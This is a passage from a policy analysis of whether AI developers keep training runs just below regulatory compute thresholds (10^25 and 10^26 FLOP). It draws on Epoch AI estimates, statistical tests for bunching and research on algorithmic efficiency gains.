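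The paper's other example concerns the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order. Cohere suggests that a developer could keep the share of biological sequence data low enough to avoid it. This would have been much more tempting than trimming a training run, because the developer could have raised its threshold from 10^23 to 10^26 operations without giving up any compute.

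Cohere says developers could do these things but cites no developer that has. It also develops models itself, so it has an interest in what the rules become. But experts who don't sell models share part of the concern. Erben and colleagues think that any definition of cumulative compute will encourage developers to design models that comply with its wording while defeating its purpose.

In the notch model, such methods reduce the loss from stopping below the threshold. If a developer can recover half of that loss by other means, the effect is the same as doubling F. With F at 10 percent of pT, the limit would rise from 1.73 to 2.09.

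Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that developers have good reason to use these methods even without a law. Compute costs money, so they already try to get the same results with less of it, and a threshold, he says, only adds to this incentive. A tiny gain in efficiency can save OpenAI or Google millions of dollars, while start-ups and universities have to economise because they have so little compute. He gives the example of a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

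This weakens Cohere's prediction in one respect. If cleaning the data is worth the expense, a developer will do it whether it trains above or below the threshold, so cleaning can't make up for a smaller run. Only methods that were not worth their cost before the rule can reduce the loss from stopping short. Moving work into computation that the rule does not count could still reduce that loss, because developers may have no reason to do it without a threshold.

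Ball contrasts compute with bank size, which the Dodd-Frank Act uses for its thresholds. Companies generally want to grow, so a rule based on size works against what they want, while a rule based on compute gives them another reason to use less of it, which they already want to do. This difference probably matters less than he suggests for developers near a threshold. A bank at its preferred size gains almost nothing from its last few loans, just as a developer gains almost nothing from the last few operations in a training run, so both can cut back slightly and lose little. Banks did bunch below the Dodd-Frank thresholds, even though they want to grow.

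It is also uncertain whether efficiency leads developers to use less compute. Erben and colleagues report that the industry has tended to put the savings into larger models. In the notch model with square-root returns, if better methods make every operation twice as productive, the most profitable run also doubles in size, because each operation earns more but costs the same. With logarithmic returns, the most profitable run stays the same size. It shrinks only for a company that needs a fixed level of capability, such as enough for a reliable customer-service chatbot, and has no use for more. If that company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it could as easily be saving money as avoiding the threshold.

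## Do recorded training runs bunch below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP?

The available data on training runs contain no clear sign of bunching below either threshold, but they are too sparse and imprecise to rule it out. The main source is Epoch AI, which estimates the training compute of AI models from what their developers disclose. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP ends before the EU duties began to apply and leaves out models below that threshold, where any bunching would be.

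### The count above each threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It believes another 22 took less but can't confidently rule out that they took more. Epoch's page still gave these numbers in late November 2026, although the newest models on the list, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP must therefore be higher by now.

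To find the models, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from companies with enough hardware for such runs, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. It also searched benchmark leaderboards for lesser-known developers whose models' scores matched those of models known to have passed 10^25 FLOP. It counts a model and the variants built on it as one.

Epoch AI gives a compute figure for 25 of the 33 models. It includes the other eight, among them OpenAI's o1 and three video generators, based on their performance and the hardware their developers had. The table groups the 25 into bins whose upper end is 1.78 times the lower end, so four bins span a factor of ten.

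| Training compute (FLOP) | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 to 1.78 × 10^25 | 8 | Inflection-2, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus |
| 1.78 to 3.16 × 10^25 | 6 | GPT-4, Grok-2 |
| 3.16 to 5.62 × 10^25 | 8 | Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o |
| 5.62 to 10 × 10^25 | 1 | GPT-4.5 |
| 1.00 to 1.78 × 10^26 | 1 | Claude Opus 4 |
| 1.78 to 3.16 × 10^26 | 0 | |
| 3.16 to 5.62 × 10^26 | 1 | Grok-3 |

In a later summary from September 2026, Epoch AI names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That makes three recorded models above 10^26 FLOP, though the figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

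Six of the eight models in the first step have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. If developers had strongly avoided the EU threshold, this range should be nearly empty. But all of these models came out before August 2025, when the duties began to apply to new models, so the list could only show whether developers reacted early. There may also have been even more models just below 10^25, which the list would not include.

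At 10^26, the result depends on the width of the steps. The table has one model in the step below the threshold and one in the step above. With steps twice as wide, there are nine below and one above. If a model were equally likely to fall on either side, at least nine of the ten would fall below the threshold only about 1 percent of the time.

That still isn't good evidence of bunching. Until mid-2025, a run of 10^26 FLOP was close to the largest any developer had carried out, and there are always fewer models near the top of the range. The nine models also aren't clustered just below the threshold. Eight used an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less, and the closest, GPT-4.5, is 36 percent below 10^26.

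xAI almost certainly began training Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, before President Trump revoked the order that required companies to report such runs. The timing might still seem suspicious, because Grok-3 came out in February 2025, a month after the revocation, and Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* had projected that the top models would pass 10^26 in 2024 if training compute continued to grow fourfold a year. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 135 days on 100,000 H100 chips at 40 percent of peak speed, and more than two months on twice as many.

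### Individual models near 10^25

The next table lists models trained with between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP whose compute either has been published by the developer or can be worked out by outsiders from details such as the number of parameters and tokens.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | Alibaba | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss research institutions | 6.7 × 10^24 |
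| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24, pre-training only |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Metabrain | Aramco | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 |

The numbers of models above and below 10^25 FLOP aren't comparable, because Epoch AI searched systematically for models above the threshold, while the list of those below it is incomplete and drawn from scattered sources. Epoch AI says the reported compute for Meta's video generator, Movie Gen, was also slightly under 10^25 FLOP.

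Some of these models have an ordinary reason to fall just below a threshold. Meta trained the Llama 3 family in several sizes, and the three that Epoch AI uses to check its estimates took 7.2 × 10^23, 6.3 × 10^24 (the 70B model) and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. When each model in a family takes six to nine times as much compute as the next smaller one, one of them will often fall a little short of any given threshold. Meta also trained a model well above 10^25, so the 70B model's position is not evidence that the company avoided that threshold.

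For other models, an assumption determines whether the estimate falls above or below 10^25 FLOP. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, so Epoch AI assumes that it took at least as much compute and lists it at 1.0 × 10^25. Epoch AI derived its estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large from the cost of training and a cloud company's prices. If Mistral paid 20 percent more per chip-hour than Epoch AI assumed, the estimate would drop to 9.2 × 10^24.

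None of these developers appears to have said publicly whether thresholds influenced the size of its models. Anthropic came closest when it told Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, but it gave no reason there for the model's size.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) noted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that there was little documentation yet of companies complying with the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose, because the law was still new. No later study seems to have tested whether training runs bunch below the compute thresholds. The lack of public admissions is weak evidence that companies don't train just below them, since a company that reduced a run's compute to avoid the EU duties would gain nothing by announcing it.

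### How errors in the estimates hide a cluster

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from a model's parameters and data, and otherwise works from the hardware or from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how it rates the results. It expects the true figure to fall within the following ranges 90 percent of the time:

- "confident" estimates: within a factor of 3
- "likely" estimates: within a factor of 10
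- "speculative" estimates: within a factor of 31

Even the best of these ranges is very wide compared with the distance that matters. Suppose a developer stops at 8 × 10^24 FLOP to leave a safety margin, and the estimate of its compute has the error that Epoch AI allows for a confident rating. If such errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimate will end up above 10^25 about 37 percent of the time. (For models with published parameters and tokens, such as Apertus, the error is usually much smaller.)

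Benchmark-based estimates can be far enough off to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curves to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. It used this method for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, among others. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. For Llama 3 70B, it estimated 2.0 × 10^25, three times the true figure. Both estimates wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

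This error makes it harder to find the developers of most interest, those who stop short of 10^25 FLOP and compensate with better data or methods. Their models score high for the compute used, so the benchmark method overestimates that compute. The better a developer compensates, the more likely the estimate is to put its model above the threshold.

Epoch AI also counts compute slightly differently from the EU. Its main figure covers pre-training, including that of any existing model used as a component. It records fine-tuning separately, whereas the EU includes it in the total. A model kept just below 10^25 FLOP under the EU definition could appear in Epoch AI's data at 8 × 10^24, and one listed there at 9.8 × 10^24 could already be over the EU threshold.

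Both legal thresholds are powers of ten, so rounding will put some compute estimates exactly on a threshold for reasons unrelated to the law. Inflection AI announced 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, which could be rounded from anything between 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25. Epoch AI's rough guesses also tend to be round figures, such as 5.0 × 10^25 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Many models have no compute estimate. Epoch AI's database had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023, according to its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Erben and colleagues write that, of the companies that had recently released models specialised in reasoning, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Coverage is worse for smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP,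 but only 156 met its criteria for being notable, such as wide use or a high training cost. As the largest runs grow, models near 10^25 FLOP will become more ordinary, and more of them may go unnoticed.

A better test would use only models with published parameter and training token counts. Epoch AI's wider database would be a reasonable place to start. The copy hosted on DataHub has separate fields for the method behind each estimate, its upper and lower bounds, and the compute used for post-training and synthetic data. But restricting the test this way would exclude most closed models, whose developers publish the least and may behave differently from developers of open models.

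### What a test with a dozen models could detect

Suppose a researcher knows the exact training compute of 12 models close to 10^25 FLOP, and suppose each model would have been equally likely to fall on either side of that threshold without the rule. Nine or more would then fall below it by chance about 7 percent of the time, and ten or more about 2 percent. The usual standard for statistical significance is a probability below 5 percent, so ten models below the threshold would meet it, but nine would not.

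Such a test would miss most real responses. If half the developers who would have landed just above the threshold trimmed their runs, an average of nine models in 12 would fall below it, and the test would detect this only 39 percent of the time. If a third did, the test would detect it 18 percent of the time.

With 23 models, the test would detect the larger response about 80 percent of the time if the compute figures were accurate. If estimation errors put 30 percent of models on the wrong side of the threshold, the expected share below it falls from 75 to 60 percent. The chance of detecting the response with 12 models then drops from 39 to 8 percent, and a researcher would need about 150 models near the threshold for an 80 percent chance.

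Assuming that models are equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold also overstates the evidence for bunching, because there are usually fewer large models than small ones. Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast based on Epoch AI's data, that 19 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP in 2023 and only four exceeded 10^25. If 60 percent of the models near the threshold would fall below it even without a rule, nine or more out of 12 would do so by chance 23 percent of the time, and ten or more 8 percent of the time, so neither result would be convincing evidence of bunching.

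### Checks at other thresholds and dates

Because the natural spread of models is so uncertain, the most useful check is to repeat the test at a level where no rule applies, such as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Most developers can't reach that level, and it has no legal significance for a new model. If models cluster just below it as much as just below 10^25, the EU threshold can't be the explanation.

Epoch AI's list contains enough models to try this roughly. Within a factor of 1.78 of 3 × 10^25, five models are below the line, eight are above it, and one, Grok-2, has an estimate of exactly 3.0 × 10^25. If each of the other 13 were equally likely to fall on either side, at least eight would be above the line 29 percent of the time. So there is no cluster below this line, as one would expect, but the comparison requires a complete list of models below 10^25.

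Analysts should choose the width of the range before looking at the data. At 10^26, the narrow steps gave one model on each side and the wide steps gave nine on one side and one on the other, so anyone who chose the width afterwards could get either an even split or a lopsided one.

Dates offer a second check on whether the EU rule caused a cluster. If it did, the cluster should be absent among models planned before lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and should grow as the Act's duties came closer to taking effect. The date training began, if known, is better for this check than the release date, because a model released in early 2024 may reflect decisions made the summer before.

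The 10^26 threshold allows a stronger test, because it lapsed at the federal level in January 2025 and took effect in California a year later. If the rules affected training runs, a cluster below 10^26 should have appeared under President Biden's order, faded in 2025 and perhaps returned as California's SB 53 approached. Waseem found that kind of pattern among companies in Pakistan. But training runs were also growing quickly, so more models would have passed 10^26 in 2025 anyway. A researcher would have to compare the change at 10^26 with the change at a nearby level, such as 3 × 10^26. Developers might also have responded differently to the federal and Californian rules, because the two impose different duties.

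A third comparison would be between developers that offer their models in the EU and those that don't. The second group has no reason to avoid the EU threshold, so a cluster of its training runs just below that threshold would point to costs, hardware or the usual spacing of model sizes. But many developers in this group are probably Chinese companies, and US export controls may limit how many chips they can get, which would make the two groups harder to compare.

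### Forecasts compared with the count

One could also check whether fewer models exceed the thresholds than earlier trends implied. Kumar and Manning project that the compute available for AI will grow at a median rate of about 4.1 times a year. They assume that 40 percent of it will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the following two years. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023.

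Those years predate almost all of the rules, and the method spreads models smoothly across sizes, so the forecast is a rough estimate of what developers would train if there were no thresholds. Kumar and Manning note that the rules could make releasing models above the thresholds less attractive, in which case their numbers would be too high.

| End of year | Forecast above 10^25 (90% interval) | Forecast above 10^26 (90% interval) |
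|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The median forecast for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had recorded. The current list of 33 covers models up to mid-2025 and is also consistent with the forecast of 45 for the end of that year. The list can't be compared with the forecast for 2026 because it lacks more than a year of releases.

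Epoch AI's own projections for 10^26 FLOP are somewhat higher. In its median scenario, about ten notable models pass that threshold by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, and over 200 by 2030. For the start of 2027, its conservative scenario, in which investment in larger computing clusters levels off, gives about ten models, and its aggressive scenario gives about 80.

Only three recorded models exceed 10^26 FLOP, far fewer than either median forecast, but this is not evidence that developers avoid the threshold. Eight models on Epoch AI's main list have no compute figure, and leading developers have released many more since then. Some may well have passed 10^26, though no one outside the company can confirm it. Developers may also have shifted compute from training to other uses faster than the forecasts assumed.

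Even a complete count probably couldn't settle the question. In the notch model, if the duties cost a tenth of a threshold-sized run, developers planning runs of up to 1.73 × 10^25 FLOP do better to stop below 10^25. Eight of the 25 models with figures on Epoch AI's list are below that upper limit. Suppose the same share of the 77 models forecast for the end of 2026 fell in that range, and all of their developers stopped below 10^25. The count above the threshold would drop to 52, which is still inside Kumar and Manning's 90 percent interval. The total could therefore show a collapse in the number of large models, but not a response confined to developers near the threshold.

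### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A developer can also reduce its training compute for reasons unrelated to the law. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI has not published a figure for either model, so the comparison is based on outsiders' inferences.

The thresholds are a poor explanation for such a reduction. GPT-4.5 was well above 10^25, and a somewhat smaller successor would carry the same EU duties. OpenAI would have had to cut the compute by about 84 percent to escape them. There was also no US duty to avoid at 10^26 when GPT-5 came out, because the federal order had been revoked and Governor Newsom had not yet signed SB 53.

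A more likely explanation is that OpenAI could get more improvement from other uses of compute. Its reasoning models, such as o1, had shown how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning after pre-training. While this stage is still small, a developer can expand it many times over with less compute than a much larger pre-training run would need. Suppose pre-training takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 10^24. Expanding reinforcement learning tenfold adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of what doubling pre-training would add. Starting from a smaller model also helps, because reinforcement learning requires the model to produce huge numbers of trial answers, and a smaller model uses less compute for each one. The finished model is also cheaper to run for customers.

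This shift complicates any comparison of training runs before and after the EU duties began, because GPT-5 came out in the same month. If other developers also moved compute out of pre-training in 2025, some of their models would have ended up below 10^25 FLOP even without the AI Act. A researcher could partly separate the two explanations by looking at models far above the threshold. A general change in training methods should reduce pre-training compute for those models too, while a response to the EU rule should appear mainly among developers that would otherwise have used slightly more than 10^25 FLOP.

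## How much can a model improve without more counted training compute?

A developer can make its models much better while holding its training compute steady. It can improve the data and the model's design, train the model on the outputs of a larger one, add reinforcement learning, or let the finished model compute for longer before it answers. Developers do all of this at every scale because it gives them better or cheaper models. Most estimates imply that a developer can match last year's model with a third of the training compute or less, but estimates of the yearly reduction range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold.

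Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how large the effect can be. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little less than the EU threshold. About seven and a half months later it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with extreme risks from AI, compares the two. They were about equally capable straight after pre-training, but with further training and time to reason before answering, the newer model was clearly better. It also cost more to run, because it generated many more tokens.

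### Better designs and better data

Design changes can save a great deal of compute, but the biggest savings are rare. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it displaced. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews these experiments, reports that the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP implies a saving of more than 20,000 times, but the experiments stopped at 10^18, so this figure is an extrapolation across five powers of ten.

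The switch to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from a better balance between parameters and training data. Leading developers made both changes years ago, so a developer near 10^25 FLOP can't gain from them again. It has to rely on smaller refinements unless someone finds another design as good as the transformer.

Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and finds that better algorithms cut compute requirements by a factor of only about 1.6 a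 year. This fits Millidge's argument.

The closest comparison for a developer that never raises its compute is between two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025, which used the same amount of training compute. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects. Based on that gap, Epoch AI calculates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of two to five each year.

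These gains don't reach every developer at once. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that shared improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers, while the compute that different developers needed for the same capability varied by a factor of up to 61. Part of the advantage evidently stays inside companies, although Heim and Koessler argued that better methods reach everyone. Two models trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the same month could therefore differ greatly in capability.

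Finding better methods also takes compute, but the EU does not count exploratory experiments towards a model's total. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* finds that final training runs account for a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its training run was smaller.

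### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student trains on the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which is more informative than only the token that actually came next. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

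This saving leaves out the teacher's training. A developer that had to train BERT first would have spent 103 percent of BERT's compute to get DistilBERT. Distillation therefore saves training compute only when the teacher already exists or the developer wants it for other reasons. That is often the case, because companies sell models in several sizes and the small ones are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, used a larger model called Behemoth to help train the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models.

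A stronger model can also generate training data for a weaker one. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated much of the data for Microsoft's phi-4, using about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Epoch AI considers phi-4 an extreme case.

A developer that keeps every model below a threshold can gain only so much from distillation. If its best model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation can reproduce much of that model's ability with less compute, but it can't produce a better model, even with another 10^25 FLOP. For that, the developer needs a stronger teacher, either a larger model of its own or one from another company, so distillation helps developers that are behind more than it helps the leading ones.

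### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning models changed this. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many steps before answering.

The early gains were large for the compute involved. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, scored 48 percent. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the added training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. OpenAI has not published these details, so both the amount of compute and the link to GPT-4o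 are guesses.

The score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Other early reasoning models used little compute for this stage. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* puts the typical amount at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, compared with more than 10^26 for all of Grok 3's training. But compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to five-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, written less than a year after the first reasoning models appeared, predicted that if this continued, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest total training runs, perhaps within a year. Its growth would then have to slow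 to about fourfold a year, the same rate as total training compute.

Public evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether that happened. In February 2026, Epoch AI wrote that there was too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post from the company Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the underlying model. According to its headline, post-training now exceeds pre-training at leading developers, but the Cursor report is second-hand and concerns a specialised coding model, so it doesn't establish post-training's share of compute at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

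Reasoning models have continued to improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index does not measure how much compute the gains took.

Reinforcement learning counts towards the EU total, so it helps a developer near the threshold mainly because it can achieve more per operation than pre-training. This advantage depends on how much pre-training the model has had. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways of splitting fixed compute budgets between the two stages. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning was 5 percent at small budgets and 32 percent at larger ones. With too little pre-training, the model had not learned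 enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

The experiments also point to a limit, because much of the gain seems to have come from making the models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but for the larger models, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts hardly rose and sometimes fell.

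### Longer answers and better tools

Part of the improvement in reasoning models comes from inference compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that extended thinking makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and that versions allowed to think longer tend to gain more. Reasoning training and longer thinking together improved early models on some science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times more training compute would have.

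Developers can also do the reverse and use more training compute so that a model needs less compute to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. The ratio may differ for a developer that wants to train less and run the model for longer.

Unlike training, inference uses compute every time the model answers. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters normally writes 1,000-token answers. At two operations per parameter per token, each answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the developer makes the answers 20 times longer to avoid another 10^25 FLOP of training, the extra inference will have used that much compute after about 2.6 billion answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number within weeks, while a specialised research tool might never reach it.

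People disagree about how much this cost limits what a model can do in practice. MIRI considers it minor for dangerous uses, citing a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A critic replied in the post's discussion that running costs do matter for the most demanding tasks that models can currently do usefully. Both could be right, since someone planning a single attack can afford far more computation per answer than a company serving millions of customers.

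Tools make a model more capable without any more training. OpenAI's o3 performs significantly better with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other software.

### Epoch AI's critique of compute-based rules

In a critique based on these developments, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter object that a simple total treats an operation in pre-training the same as one in reasoning training, although the second may add far more capability. They also point out that the usual count leaves out compute that shapes the model indirectly, such as the compute used to train a teacher or reward model. No count of training compute can reflect what a model gains from tools and longer thinking once people use it.

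Epoch AI and its co-authors think periodic updates to the threshold are probably not enough, because the mix of training methods is changing and nobody has a good measure of how much capability each method adds per operation. Periodic updates would be enough if training methods had only become more efficient at a steady rate.

Google DeepMind develops models above the thresholds, so it has an interest in how regulators treat compute. But the critique does not call for abandoning compute as a measure. It predicts that the most advanced capabilities will keep appearing in models with the largest compute budgets, so compute would still be useful for choosing which models to examine.

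### Why estimates of yearly progress differ

Researchers usually combine improvements in data and methods into one number, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The best-known estimate is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pre-training compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 3, per year. The estimate excludes reinforcement learning and almost everything else that happens after pre-training.

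Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured a broader kind of capability. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Three families of Meta's Llama models give an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

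The result is sensitive to k, which was estimated from only 12 models. The factor is 4 with the Llama 2 family alone and 20 with Llama 3.1 alone. Across all three families, the estimates range from 1 to 50.

The formula also helps explain why developers moved compute into reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer has 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and uses a sixth of it for reinforcement learning, the same proportion as R1-Zero. The smaller pre-training run lowers the model's score by 0.168 × ln 1.2, or about 0.03 points on the scale. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.51 points above GPT-4o, although longer thinking accounts for part of that.

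MIRI's much higher estimate is for catching up with a capability that some model already has. For each level of capability, MIRI identified the models that had reached it with the least compute so far, and drew a line through these records from 2023 to 2025. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. In an average that gives more weight to levels with better data, it falls 57-fold a year, which MIRI rounds to 60.

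Catching up is easier than leading, partly because followers can train on the outputs of existing models (distillation). Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate, while MIRI included them. MIRI also used each model's score with the most thinking time but generally counted only its pre-training compute, so some of the apparent efficiency comes from compute that MIRI didn't count.

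Individual results range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level of capability. A critic of the post suspected that the result depended mainly on two models with unusually high compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Removing them lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other problems remain, since developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions can leak into the training data. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

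Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, revised his view in a February 2026 piece for Epoch AI. He put progress at around 10-fold a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He presents this as a best guess and thinks the existing evidence is poor.

| Estimate | What it measures | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Range |
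|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Better algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for equally good text prediction | 3 | 1.5–64, after a later data update |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for the same benchmark performance, leading models only | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training compute, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
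| MIRI, 2025 | Least compute needed to match an existing capability | 16–60 | 2–200, for its overall estimate of 20 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites even larger numbers for the falling price of using AI, with declines of 9- to 900-fold a year for a fixed capability. But these also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and smaller models that cost more to train. The paper also cites an estimate for open models that removes the effect of hardware and finds a decline of about 3-fold.

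All the main estimates have another weakness, which is that they assume better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. The LSTM experiments suggest that some methods save much more in large runs, so part of the measured progress may have come from developers making their runs bigger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, a developer that stopped scaling would eventually stop improving. The paper also offers a less pessimistic explanation, that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If more developers stayed near 10^25 FLOP, they would have a reason to look for methods that work well at that scale.

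### Who gains from better efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. Better methods and cheaper hardware cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money.

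Suppose a capability takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP to reach this year, and methods improve sixfold a year. Next year, a developer can reach it with 10^25 FLOP. But a developer that uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP again will get a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP this year, so the developer using 10^25 FLOP will still be a year behind.

Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and to spread later. These developers' advantage can grow if they increase their spending faster than others or keep their best methods secret. It shrinks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvement now has very little value.

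A developer just below a compute threshold therefore keeps improving its models, but they don't necessarily become more competitive. If its rivals use the same methods with 50 times the compute, their models improve too.

### What 10^25 FLOP buys now

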